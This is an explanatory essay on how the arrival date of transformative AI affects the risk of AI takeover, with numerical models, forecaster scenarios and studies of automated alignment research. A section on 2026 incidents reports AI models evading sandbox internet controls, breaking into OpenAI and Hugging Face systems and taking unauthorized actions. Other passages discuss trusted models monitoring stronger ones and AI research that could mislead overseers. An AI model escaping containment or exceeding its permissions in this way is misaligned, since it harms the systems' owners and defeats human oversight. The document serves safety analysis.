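Funders can approve money quickly, but recruiting and training people takes longer. Coefficient Giving first spoke with Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, and approved a first $10 million for it 12 days later. The institute must still recruit the mathematicians, and they must learn the field. Coefficient Giving says organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money received in two years. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time.

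Hiring more researchers makes up for some lost time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that researchers can work on different parts of the alignment problem in parallel, and that a larger pool will tend to include more talented people. But he also expects that each researcher may achieve less as the field grows and that the easiest discoveries will come first. Twice as many researchers might therefore accomplish less in five years than the original group would in ten.

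Some preparation has steps that must happen in order. A government that wants to regulate AI has to pass a law, set up a regulator and give companies time to comply. Countries that agreed to limit AI would have to develop and test ways to check each other's compliance before relying on them. Even inspections between companies are at an early stage. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making organisation, is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories.

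Forethought gives several examples of work that would do little good if AI research became fully automated in 2027. Students need years to become researchers, and junior politicians need years to reach influential offices. Building a strong AI safety community in China would also probably take a long time. In its 2027 scenario, Forethought expects no major US government investment in AI safety research and no binding international agreements on transformative AI. In its 2035 scenario, governments and companies would have had years of experience with AI at the 2026 level.

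### Why the last months might count most

The strongest objection to the idea that preparation builds up steadily is that the best time for safety work may be just before arrival. McAleese notes that researchers can only guess which techniques will produce the first superintelligence, and that experiments on the wrong kind of system may be of little use. Their guesses should improve as arrival approaches. AI can also do more of the work by then. Once AI can do a job, a funder can run as many copies as it can afford, without finding and training each worker.

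If that is right, extra early years add less to preparation. Suppose the last year before arrival is worth five ordinary years of safety work. Arrival in three years then allows the equivalent of seven ordinary years of work, and arrival in ten years allows 14, twice as much. If the last year is worth 50 ordinary years, the totals are 52 and 59, so the later date allows only 13% more.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI can already do. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each one, four AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the existing research, and then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix the problem in a small, openly available model. Each of the five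 repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each kind of misbehaviour. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

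The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. This made it harder to score well by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

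The comparison gave the agents an advantage because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Each winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated its score. The result is still impressive, since AI can make large numbers of attempts cheaply. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 further runs.

The most relevant test for future systems used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training. The two models were also close in ability, so the experiment doesn't show that a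 model could do the same for one far more capable than itself.

The study is good evidence that AI can quickly fix problems people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about problems that have no benchmark because they are rare or new. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that some failures may appear only when AI works on a task for days, and that the slow experiments this requires could make alignment progress more slowly than AI capabilities. Anthropic adds that the failures in the study were narrower than those in real products.

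The agents also benefited from years of human work. People had built the benchmarks, and 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy drew on an approach published in 2023. When the researchers removed the literature review from one sycophancy run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. This was a single comparison, so the difference could be partly chance. But it suggests that AI labour makes earlier research more valuable instead of replacing it, and if transformative AI arrived early, it would have less research to draw on.

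### Whether people could trust the results

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to leave the work until the end. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI. They argue that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model was safe, even if those systems weren't trying to deceive anyone.

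The argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely release a superintelligence just to see whether it behaves well. Researchers have to judge it from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. There is no clear right answer about how much this evidence proves, and human judgement of it may be systematically wrong. If people train AIs to do research by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people can't spot. AIs may also make mistakes unlike any a human would make, and many copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

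Shared mistakes can make a large body of evidence much weaker than it looks. Suppose a company runs five tests on a new model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is also a 5% chance that all five rest on the same false assumption that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would barely reduce that chance.

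In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company building superintelligence might discover its mistake only after releasing a misaligned system. They think that AI researchers must therefore do these hard-to-judge tasks reliably the first time, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to train them for this.

This reply shows that the value of the last months depends on people having already found ways to check research done by AIs, though it doesn't show that the early years are more productive than those months. Some of the checking could wait for better AI, but people would then need a reason to trust the AI that did it.

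### When more preparation would lower the risk

Extra time to prepare reduces the risk of takeover most if people can solve alignment but need a long time to do it. If alignment is very easy, companies' ordinary methods will work even if transformative AI arrives soon. If it is practically impossible, a few more years won't help.

In this invented example, two forecasters agree about the danger in each case but disagree about how likely the cases are.

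| Case | Takeover risk if AI arrives in 3 years | Takeover risk if AI arrives in 10 years | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very easy | 2% | 2% | 40% | 50% |
| Alignment is middling | 60% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Alignment is practically impossible | 90% | 90% | 20% | 40% |

Ana's overall risk estimate for arrival in three years is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%, or 42.8%. Ben's is 43.0%. If AI arrives in ten years instead, Ana's estimate falls to 26.8% and Ben's to 39.0%. Only the middling case changes, with seven more years lowering its risk by 40 percentage points. Ana gives that case a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%, so her total falls by 16 points and his by four.

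A high estimate of takeover risk is not enough to show that extra time would help much. Someone almost certain that alignment is impossible would expect a few more years to make little difference, and so would someone almost certain that it is easy.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one case. AI agents fixed measurable problems quickly, which suggests that parts of alignment may be easy. But Bowkis and colleagues note that methods for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow, which would make it very hard to know whether the methods worked. It seems reasonable to give the middling case substantial weight, but there is no good way to measure how much.

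If preparation includes politics, extra years might also reduce the risk in the table's bottom row, where alignment is practically impossible. Governments might use that time to recognise that nobody could align superintelligence, and stop companies from building it. The risk would stay at 90% only if both the technical problem and the political one were practically impossible to solve.

A more troubling objection is that preparation can increase the risk. A company with little safety research might hesitate to release a powerful model, whereas one with hundreds of reassuring but flawed studies might release it. This danger is real, but it is mainly a reason to prepare differently, for example through research that finds errors in safety tests, which would make such a company more cautious. More preparation lowers the risk to the extent that it improves people's judgement or control of AI,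 rather than just their confidence.

### The incidents of 2026 as warnings

Having fewer years to prepare would matter less if people prepared quickly once they saw clear signs of danger. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems, which tested how quickly companies could react.

The most serious case happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

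Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took unauthorised actions there. All these models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often the public versions would behave this way.

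Both companies then made changes within weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), published on 18 August. Its new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and they automatically pause the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also kept many tasks on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety research.

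Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic. It also paused some training environments while it improved their security, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Gizmodo reported that these reassignments began in early April, around the time Anthropic said it would not publicly release its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. The reassignments therefore began months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

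The companies could make these changes quickly because they already had the engineers, computers and authority they needed. OpenAI also asked outside experts at METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Redwood was available partly because Coefficient Giving had helped it get started and continued to fund it (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Redwood's quick response in 2026 depended on money and training from earlier years.

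Noticing the danger took longer. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so their independent investigation can't explain these failures.

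Understanding the problem is harder still. Anthropic admitted its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. But it says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, and some of the work gets harder as models advance. It also called for a way for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development and verify each other's compliance, which no single company can set up in a few weeks.

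The incidents suggest that a visible warning can quickly produce better security and monitoring, but reliable tests and agreements between rivals take longer. Roughly three months passed between the first signs of the behaviour at OpenAI and the announcement of its training pause, about a sixth of the AI Futures Project's 18-month full-speed scenario. If most of the danger came in the last few months of such a scenario, a similar delay then could use up most of the time left to respond.

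## What else changes with the arrival date

The argument from preparation assumes that nothing else about an early arrival offsets the lost preparation time. But other things also vary with the date, and some may lower the risk. If transformative AI arrives early, it will probably improve faster afterwards, and governments will have had less time to get used to it. But it will probably resemble the language models of 2026, which may be easier to align than whatever comes after them, and fewer companies and countries will be competing to build it.

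### Why early arrival suggests a fast takeoff

Takeoff speed, meaning how fast capabilities rise after arrival, is probably the most important of these links between date and risk. An early arrival is evidence of a fast takeoff, because if each improvement in AI takes little money, time or thought, AI will reach any given milestone sooner and move past it faster.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* puts numbers on the distance AI has to cover. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Its best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, crossing that gap takes

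years = log 10,000 ÷ log g

The crossing takes four years if growth is tenfold each year and two years if it is 100-fold. Faster growth also means AI reaches the 20% level sooner. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the compute-centric model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and software both improved faster than expected, and with newer data its median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

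Forethought gives another reason to expect early takeoffs to be fast. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and helping to make more of them. Better software can take effect almost immediately, while more chips may require new factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster processes earlier, so an early takeoff would probably come mainly from better software, and a later one would be more likely to depend on chip production.

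Economic growth is a rough check on takeoff speed. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. For output to double during 2030 after a slow takeoff, growth would have had to average about 19% from the start of 2026, and nothing like that has happened. Anyone who expects output to double that early must therefore also expect a fast takeoff by this definition.

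A fast takeoff makes takeover more likely partly because it could make it harder to use weaker, trusted AI models to restrain stronger ones. Forethought considers methods of this kind the most workable way to prevent takeover. The trusted models would monitor the stronger ones, help train them, protect important computer systems from attack and contribute to alignment research. If capabilities rise quickly, the newest model may be far more capable than any model that people have good reason to trust.

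Takeoff could still be slow even if transformative AI arrives early. In some of the simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until companies get more chips. The speed depends largely on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. If AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, progress can keep accelerating without extra chips. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. That leaves a 40% chance of a longer gap, which would give people much more time to react.

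### Spare computing power

OpenAI has argued that early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. One of their reasons was that early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. If a large stock is available when someone works out how to use it, capabilities could jump.

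*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this case in more detail, although its authors don't fully accept it. They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they claim that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely, because new chip technology or a rush of investment could suddenly increase the supply of computing power. A moratorium on large training runs could have the same effect if companies kept buying chips in the meantime.

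If a company could immediately use 100 times as much computing power, it would need only another 100-fold increase to cross the 10,000-fold gap. With tenfold growth each year, that would take two years instead of four. But an early arrival with no spare chips could be just as fast if automated research raised the growth rate from tenfold to 100-fold a year. The software and overhang arguments therefore have opposite implications for which arrival dates bring the fastest takeoffs, and either could be right.

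Choosing between them requires knowing what limits progress once AI can do AI research. Early takeoffs could be very fast if good ideas are the bottleneck, because automated researchers could speed things up with whatever chips they already have. If experiments are the bottleneck, the supply of chips determines the pace, and a large unused stock would be more dangerous. The evidence is mixed. In a later essay, OpenAI attributes progress in AI mainly to increasing computing power, which suggests that chips matter a lot, but Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. It would help to see how much a company's progress accelerated when it gained AI labour but no extra chips. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, and OpenAI's finding of only a small increase, don't settle this.

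The overhang argument also requires the stock of unused computing power to grow over time. Companies in a close race have strong reasons to use their chips as soon as they get them, so the stock could stay small for years. It would be more likely to build up under a ban that restricted training but not chip production. Spare computing power is therefore a weak reason to expect early arrival to be safer in general, though it does justify care in designing a ban. Even OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* expects the last stages of the transition to happen quickly, however slowly it begins.

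### Governments and warnings

If transformative AI arrived in 2035 instead of 2027, governments would have eight more years to learn about AI, and if it arrived in 2045 they would have 18. Forethought expects those years to bring useful advances in fields such as cybersecurity, mathematics and the design of institutions. AI at roughly its current level would also spread through the economy. Officials might use it to make better decisions, but others could use it to spread misinformation or develop biological weapons. Forethought weakly expects the overall effect to be good.

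Extra years may achieve less than this suggests if governments mostly respond to problems they can already see. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* makes this point about regulation, arguing that the most useful time to write rules is after companies have released very powerful systems but before AGI. Ten years without visible problems could then achieve less than two years in which AI obviously worried people, and the speed of takeoff would matter more than the date.

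Takeoff speed also affects the number of warnings. The most useful warnings come from AI that is capable enough to cause a serious accident but not to take over. If such accidents happened at random about twice a year, three years at that stage would produce an average of six. Three months would produce an average of 0.5, with about a 61% chance of none.

The break-ins of 2026 have already provided some warnings, so there will have been some even if transformative AI arrives early. A long series of minor incidents might also make people complacent. But early arrival combined with a fast takeoff would leave few chances to learn from incidents involving AI close to the dangerous level, and little time to act on those lessons. On balance, this makes early arrival more dangerous.

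### Whether today's AI is easier to align

The most serious reason to think early arrival might be safer is the kind of AI that would arrive. Researchers once expected to reach AGI by training agents from scratch in games and simulated worlds. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who points out that such agents would have learned to survive or win while knowing little about human values. People would have had to specify what they wanted and teach the agents to understand it. Large language models learn a lot about human preferences from human text, and Leike argues that the goals they start with are fairly easy to change.

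If superintelligence arrives soon, it will probably come from this line of development, whereas a later one could come from a method nobody has invented yet. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think takeover might be less likely if superintelligence arrives early.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI built with current methods has a 20% chance of taking over, and AI built with a new method has a 40% chance. If AI that arrives early is 90% likely to be built with current methods, the risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%, or 22%. If AI that arrives late is only 40% likely to be built with them, the risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40%, or 32%. Late arrival would then be safer only if extra preparation reduced the risk by more than ten percentage points.

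It's very uncertain whether the real difference is that large. An AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else, as a fraudster does. Current methods are also changing. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo considers it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems, trained by trial and error on much longer and far more varied tasks, could automate nearly all AI research. Such training would bring back some of the features that worried Leike about game-playing agents. A new method might also be safer, especially if researchers had time to look for one. This factor probably offsets some of the danger of early arrival, but there's little reason to think it offsets all of it.

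### Fewer competitors

A company that fears losing a race may skip safety tests or release a model it doesn't fully trust. A smaller group of competitors might find it easier to agree to slow down. Four companies form six pairs of rivals that need to trust each other, while 12 companies form 66.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* lists reasons agreement may be easier if AI arrives early. When it was written, there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western, and most openly supported safety work. Training a leading model also takes so much computing power that outsiders can easily tell who is doing it. Later, costs could fall, employees could leave to start rival companies, and Chinese developers could catch up. National security concerns would then make agreement harder.

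Forethought adds that AI safety researchers currently have close links with the leading companies. If those companies build the first transformative AI, they are more likely to use new safety methods the researchers develop. Researchers would probably have less influence over a government project, and less still if the leading developers were in China.

These are advantages only if people use them. A few companies can still race each other, and early arrival would leave them less time to negotiate and to build ways of checking compliance. Companies might also be more cautious later, if the public understood the danger better by then. In its later essay, OpenAI promised to hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and also called for broader interventions. Having few competitors had evidently not been enough to produce those interventions. Having fewer competitors probably lowers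 the risk somewhat if AI arrives early, but an agreement would lower it much more.

### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's January 2026 note covers many of these factors together. The table adds some details to the note's three scenarios for the full automation of AI research. The last two rows give rough guesses by one contributor, Mia, about which country would gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else).

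| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely developer | One of the current leading US companies | Probably in the US, but perhaps a newer company, a government project or a Chinese developer | US and China about equally likely to lead |
| Use of AI before then | Limited outside software | About a decade of wide use | Deeply integrated into the economy |
| Progress afterwards | Rapid, mainly through software | Probably slower | Probably slower still, perhaps with a long period of using human-level AI |
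| US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The note concludes that takeover risk is quite likely lower if AI arrives later, even though current methods might be unusually safe. It doesn't give a takeover probability for each scenario, so it doesn't indicate how much lower the risk would be.

It might seem to follow that people trying to prevent takeover should concentrate on the 2027 scenario, where the danger is greatest. Forethought disagrees, because a high risk isn't necessarily one that people can reduce. The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how well the future would go otherwise. For each scenario, Forethought calculates:

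value of work against takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

Mia and another contributor, Will, estimated the last term separately. They considered several ways the future could go badly without an AI takeover, including a small group seizing power, a war or pandemic, and leaders with bad values. Both gave the 2035 scenario the highest value, which was 29% above the 2027 value in Mia's estimate and 54% above it in Will's. The main concern for 2027 was that very few people would end up with nearly all the power, while for 2045 it was the greater influence of authoritarian governments.

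Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may achieve the larger reduction. Donors may do better to focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations would have time to grow and might be able to pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour. For work on improving the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively favours even later dates, since such work is wasted if AI takes over.

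These comparisons also leave out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the 2035 scenario twice as likely as the 2027 one would need to reduce the risk in 2027 by 2.6 to 3 points, instead of 1.3 to 1.5, to match each one-point reduction in 2035. Forethought also admits that its value estimates could have put the 2027 scenario first if it had made them on a different day or with a slightly different model. The distinction between where the risk is highest and where effort does the most good is more reliable than the numbers.

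### Learning that arrival is early and making it early

In a 2022 discussion with another forecaster about what shorter timelines should imply about risk, Christiano gave about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He used "singularity" to mean roughly the point at which AI transforms the world, for example by making the economy double every year or two. He asked whether shorter timelines should change any of the disagreements about AI risk that he had listed in a recent essay.

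The other forecaster thought most of them would stay the same. But if Christiano put a 50% chance on a singularity by 2030, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings, less progress on alignment and a significantly higher risk of disaster. Political efforts would be less effective, and a single project would be more likely to pull ahead.

The forecaster contrasted this with a slower future, in which people are still in control in 2035 and the singularity is still at least five years away. By then, cheap and impressive AI would have reshaped the economy and caused some minor disasters. There would probably be treaties, and ten times as many brilliant alignment researchers with at least five years' experience. The forecaster thought such a world had a better than even chance of turning out well, but expected transformative AI to arrive sooner.

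This was advice about what to infer from an early arrival date. Some items on the list, such as the shortage of experienced researchers, would be effects of having less time. The faster takeoff wouldn't be, because easy AI progress causes both the short wait and the fast takeoff. Christiano has since shortened his forecast considerably and now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so by the same reasoning he should now expect more of the dangers on the list. But delaying AI wouldn't necessarily remove all of them.

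The difference can be large even when delay does help. In this invented example, AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. Easy progress leads to early arrival 80% of the time, and hard progress does so 20% of the time.

| | Takeover risk if AI arrives early | Takeover risk if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is easy | 50% | 40% |
| Progress is hard | 20% | 10% |

Late arrival lowers the risk by ten percentage points in each row. But progress is easy in 80% of the worlds where AI arrives early, so their average risk is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%. Progress is easy in only 20% of the worlds where AI arrives late, so their average risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. The conditional risk curve therefore falls by 28 points from early to late arrival.

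If a treaty delays AI in a world where it would have arrived early, progress is still 80% likely to be easy, because the treaty doesn't make ideas harder to find. The risk falls from 44% to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. The delay removes 10 points of risk, and the other 18 points of the slope come from differences between the kinds of worlds where AI arrives early and those where it arrives late. In the earlier example of the "powerful AI" and "ordinary technology" views, the whole slope came from such differences.

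The curve can also make delay look less useful than it is. In the example about current and new methods, early arrival had a 22% risk. Suppose that extra preparation lowers the risk from each method by ten points, to 10% for current methods and 30% for new ones. Late arrival then also has a 22% risk (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%), so the curve is flat. But if a delay allowed ten more years of preparation without changing the methods companies used, the risk would be 12% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%), a ten-point benefit that the flat curve doesn't show.

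The same caution applies to arguments for speeding AI up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* suggests that it could be worth giving up some time now to gain more time during takeoff. One commenter guessed that a pause might gain six months with current AI but lose three months with more advanced AI. The pause would then help on balance only if a month at the advanced level is worth less than two months now. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the pause a bad trade. Both commenters' figures are guesses, and time during takeoff would be that valuable only if people could use it well.

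A third commenter compared two possible worlds. In one, alignment is hard and the technology allows a fast takeoff, so acceleration reduces the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter a lot, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. With these numbers, even a 3% chance of being in the second world would favour acceleration. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that acceleration helps so much in the second world, which would require early arrival itself to slow the takeoff.

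## Mathematical models of timing and risk

Whether speeding AI up or slowing it down would lower the risk depends on how much an extra year improves safety and what dangers people face while they wait. Nobody knows either quantity. Mathematical models can show which answers follow from which assumptions, but they can't supply the quantities themselves.

### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it grows the longer humanity stays in that condition. McAleese gives the examples of a large asteroid strike and a nuclear war. People face a step risk once, when they make a particular transition.

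*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that mountain climbing involves both kinds of risk. Each day climbers spend near the summit adds to the danger from thin air. The danger of a fall depends on how far they climb, regardless of how many days they take.

Delay always adds state risk, but it reduces step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer. AI can pose both kinds of risk. Creating the first superintelligence is a step risk, while a powerful model that already exists poses a state risk because it could act against its developers' wishes on any day it runs.

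### Hazard rates

To add up dangers over time, modellers use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard rates for each month gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability that the event has happened by the end is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11.3%. The probability is a little below 12% because the event can happen in a later month only if it hasn't happened in an earlier one.

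Solving the formula for the cumulative hazard gives H = −ln(1 − P). A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% probability to 0.511. Reducing the probability from 75% to 40% therefore means reducing the cumulative hazard by about 63%.

Hazard and probability are almost the same for small risks but very different for large ones. Halving the hazard cuts a 10% risk to about 5%, but it cuts a 75% risk only to 50%, not 37.5%. Safety work can therefore remove much of the hazard in a very risky world and still leave a high probability of disaster.

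The formula can also extend a forecast to a later year. Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover by 2036 corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.431 over ten years. Four more years at the same rate would bring the total to 0.603, or a 45% chance by 2040. But the rate probably won't stay constant. It should rise as AI becomes capable of takeover, and it might fall sharply afterwards if people learn to control such systems.

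### Other dangers while people wait

McAleese models how to minimise existential risk from every source. He starts with the chance that superintelligence would have caused an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, when he was writing. He thought this chance could have been 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment. Ord had put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 10%, but he allowed for a large future safety effort. McAleese chose 50%, which he called very uncertain.

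He then guessed that solving alignment would take about 50 years, so each year of delay lowers the risk by about one percentage point. If t is the number of years after 2022, the risk from superintelligence that arrives at that time is

p(t) = 50% − t × 1%

Delaying superintelligence prolongs exposure to other existential risks, which an aligned superintelligence could remove. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. This is about 300 times smaller than the one-percentage-point reduction in risk from another year of alignment research.

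McAleese's condition is that delay lowers total existential risk if a year of waiting reduces AI risk by more than it increases the other risks. A slightly more exact version uses the hazard rate b from everything except AI. The chance that humanity gets through both kinds of danger is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))

This chance rises with delay as long as

yearly fall in p > b × (1 − p)

If the risk from AI, p, is 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, delay lowers the total risk as long as other hazards are below 2% a year. McAleese gives a break-even figure of about 1%. The exact figure is higher because half of the worlds destroyed by another disaster would have been lost to AI anyway.

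Other new technologies could make delaying AI more dangerous. McAleese adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangerous inventions and gets a combined risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concludes that hurrying AI development might reduce total risk if these technologies are more dangerous than AI, or if the danger from them is growing.

Comparing the two totals can mislead, though, because the decision depends on how much each risk changes in a year. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Hurrying makes more sense if one especially dangerous technology is about to arrive and an aligned superintelligence could protect people from it. Even then, governments might do better to slow that technology.

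A forecast of takeover alone leaves out these other disasters, so it can make delay look better than it is. Suppose other hazards have a 3% chance of destroying humanity each year, and delaying superintelligence by ten years lowers p from 50% to 40%. Humanity would have a 74% chance of surviving the delay. If every AI catastrophe is a takeover, the chance of takeover falls from 50% to 0.74 × 40%, or about 30%, partly because other hazards might destroy humanity before AI could take over. But the total chance of catastrophe rises from 50% to about 56%.

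The weakest assumption is that risk falls by a steady one percentage point a year. McAleese expects some influences to speed up alignment progress and others to slow it down, and guesses that their combined effect is roughly linear. He adds that progress will be linear on average even if it is uneven. But an average over 50 years doesn't show how much progress to expect in the next five. His line implies a risk of 44% if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and 32% if it arrives in 2040, and the 12-point difference comes entirely from his guess that alignment takes 50 years.

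### When waiting stops paying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the most expected years of life. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where the operation may become safer if the patient waits, but the patient may die first.

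In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. Launching it successfully raises that to 1,400 years by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching now would give more expected years of life at any risk of failure below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

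People can also wait while safety improves. If the risk starts at p₀, then after t years it is

P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Here r is the continuous rate of safety progress. A 10% improvement each year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. Risk falls in proportion to its current level, so a 50% risk drops to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two, and each further year removes fewer percentage points.

Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Expected years of life are then

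E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) ÷ m₁

The first term counts the years people live before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until launch by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

P(t) = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts at or below this level, waiting isn't worthwhile. Otherwise, people should wait until it falls to this level. After that, another year of waiting would reduce AI risk too little to make up for the deaths from other causes during that year.

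For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly safety improvement | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays come from moderate progress. Very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

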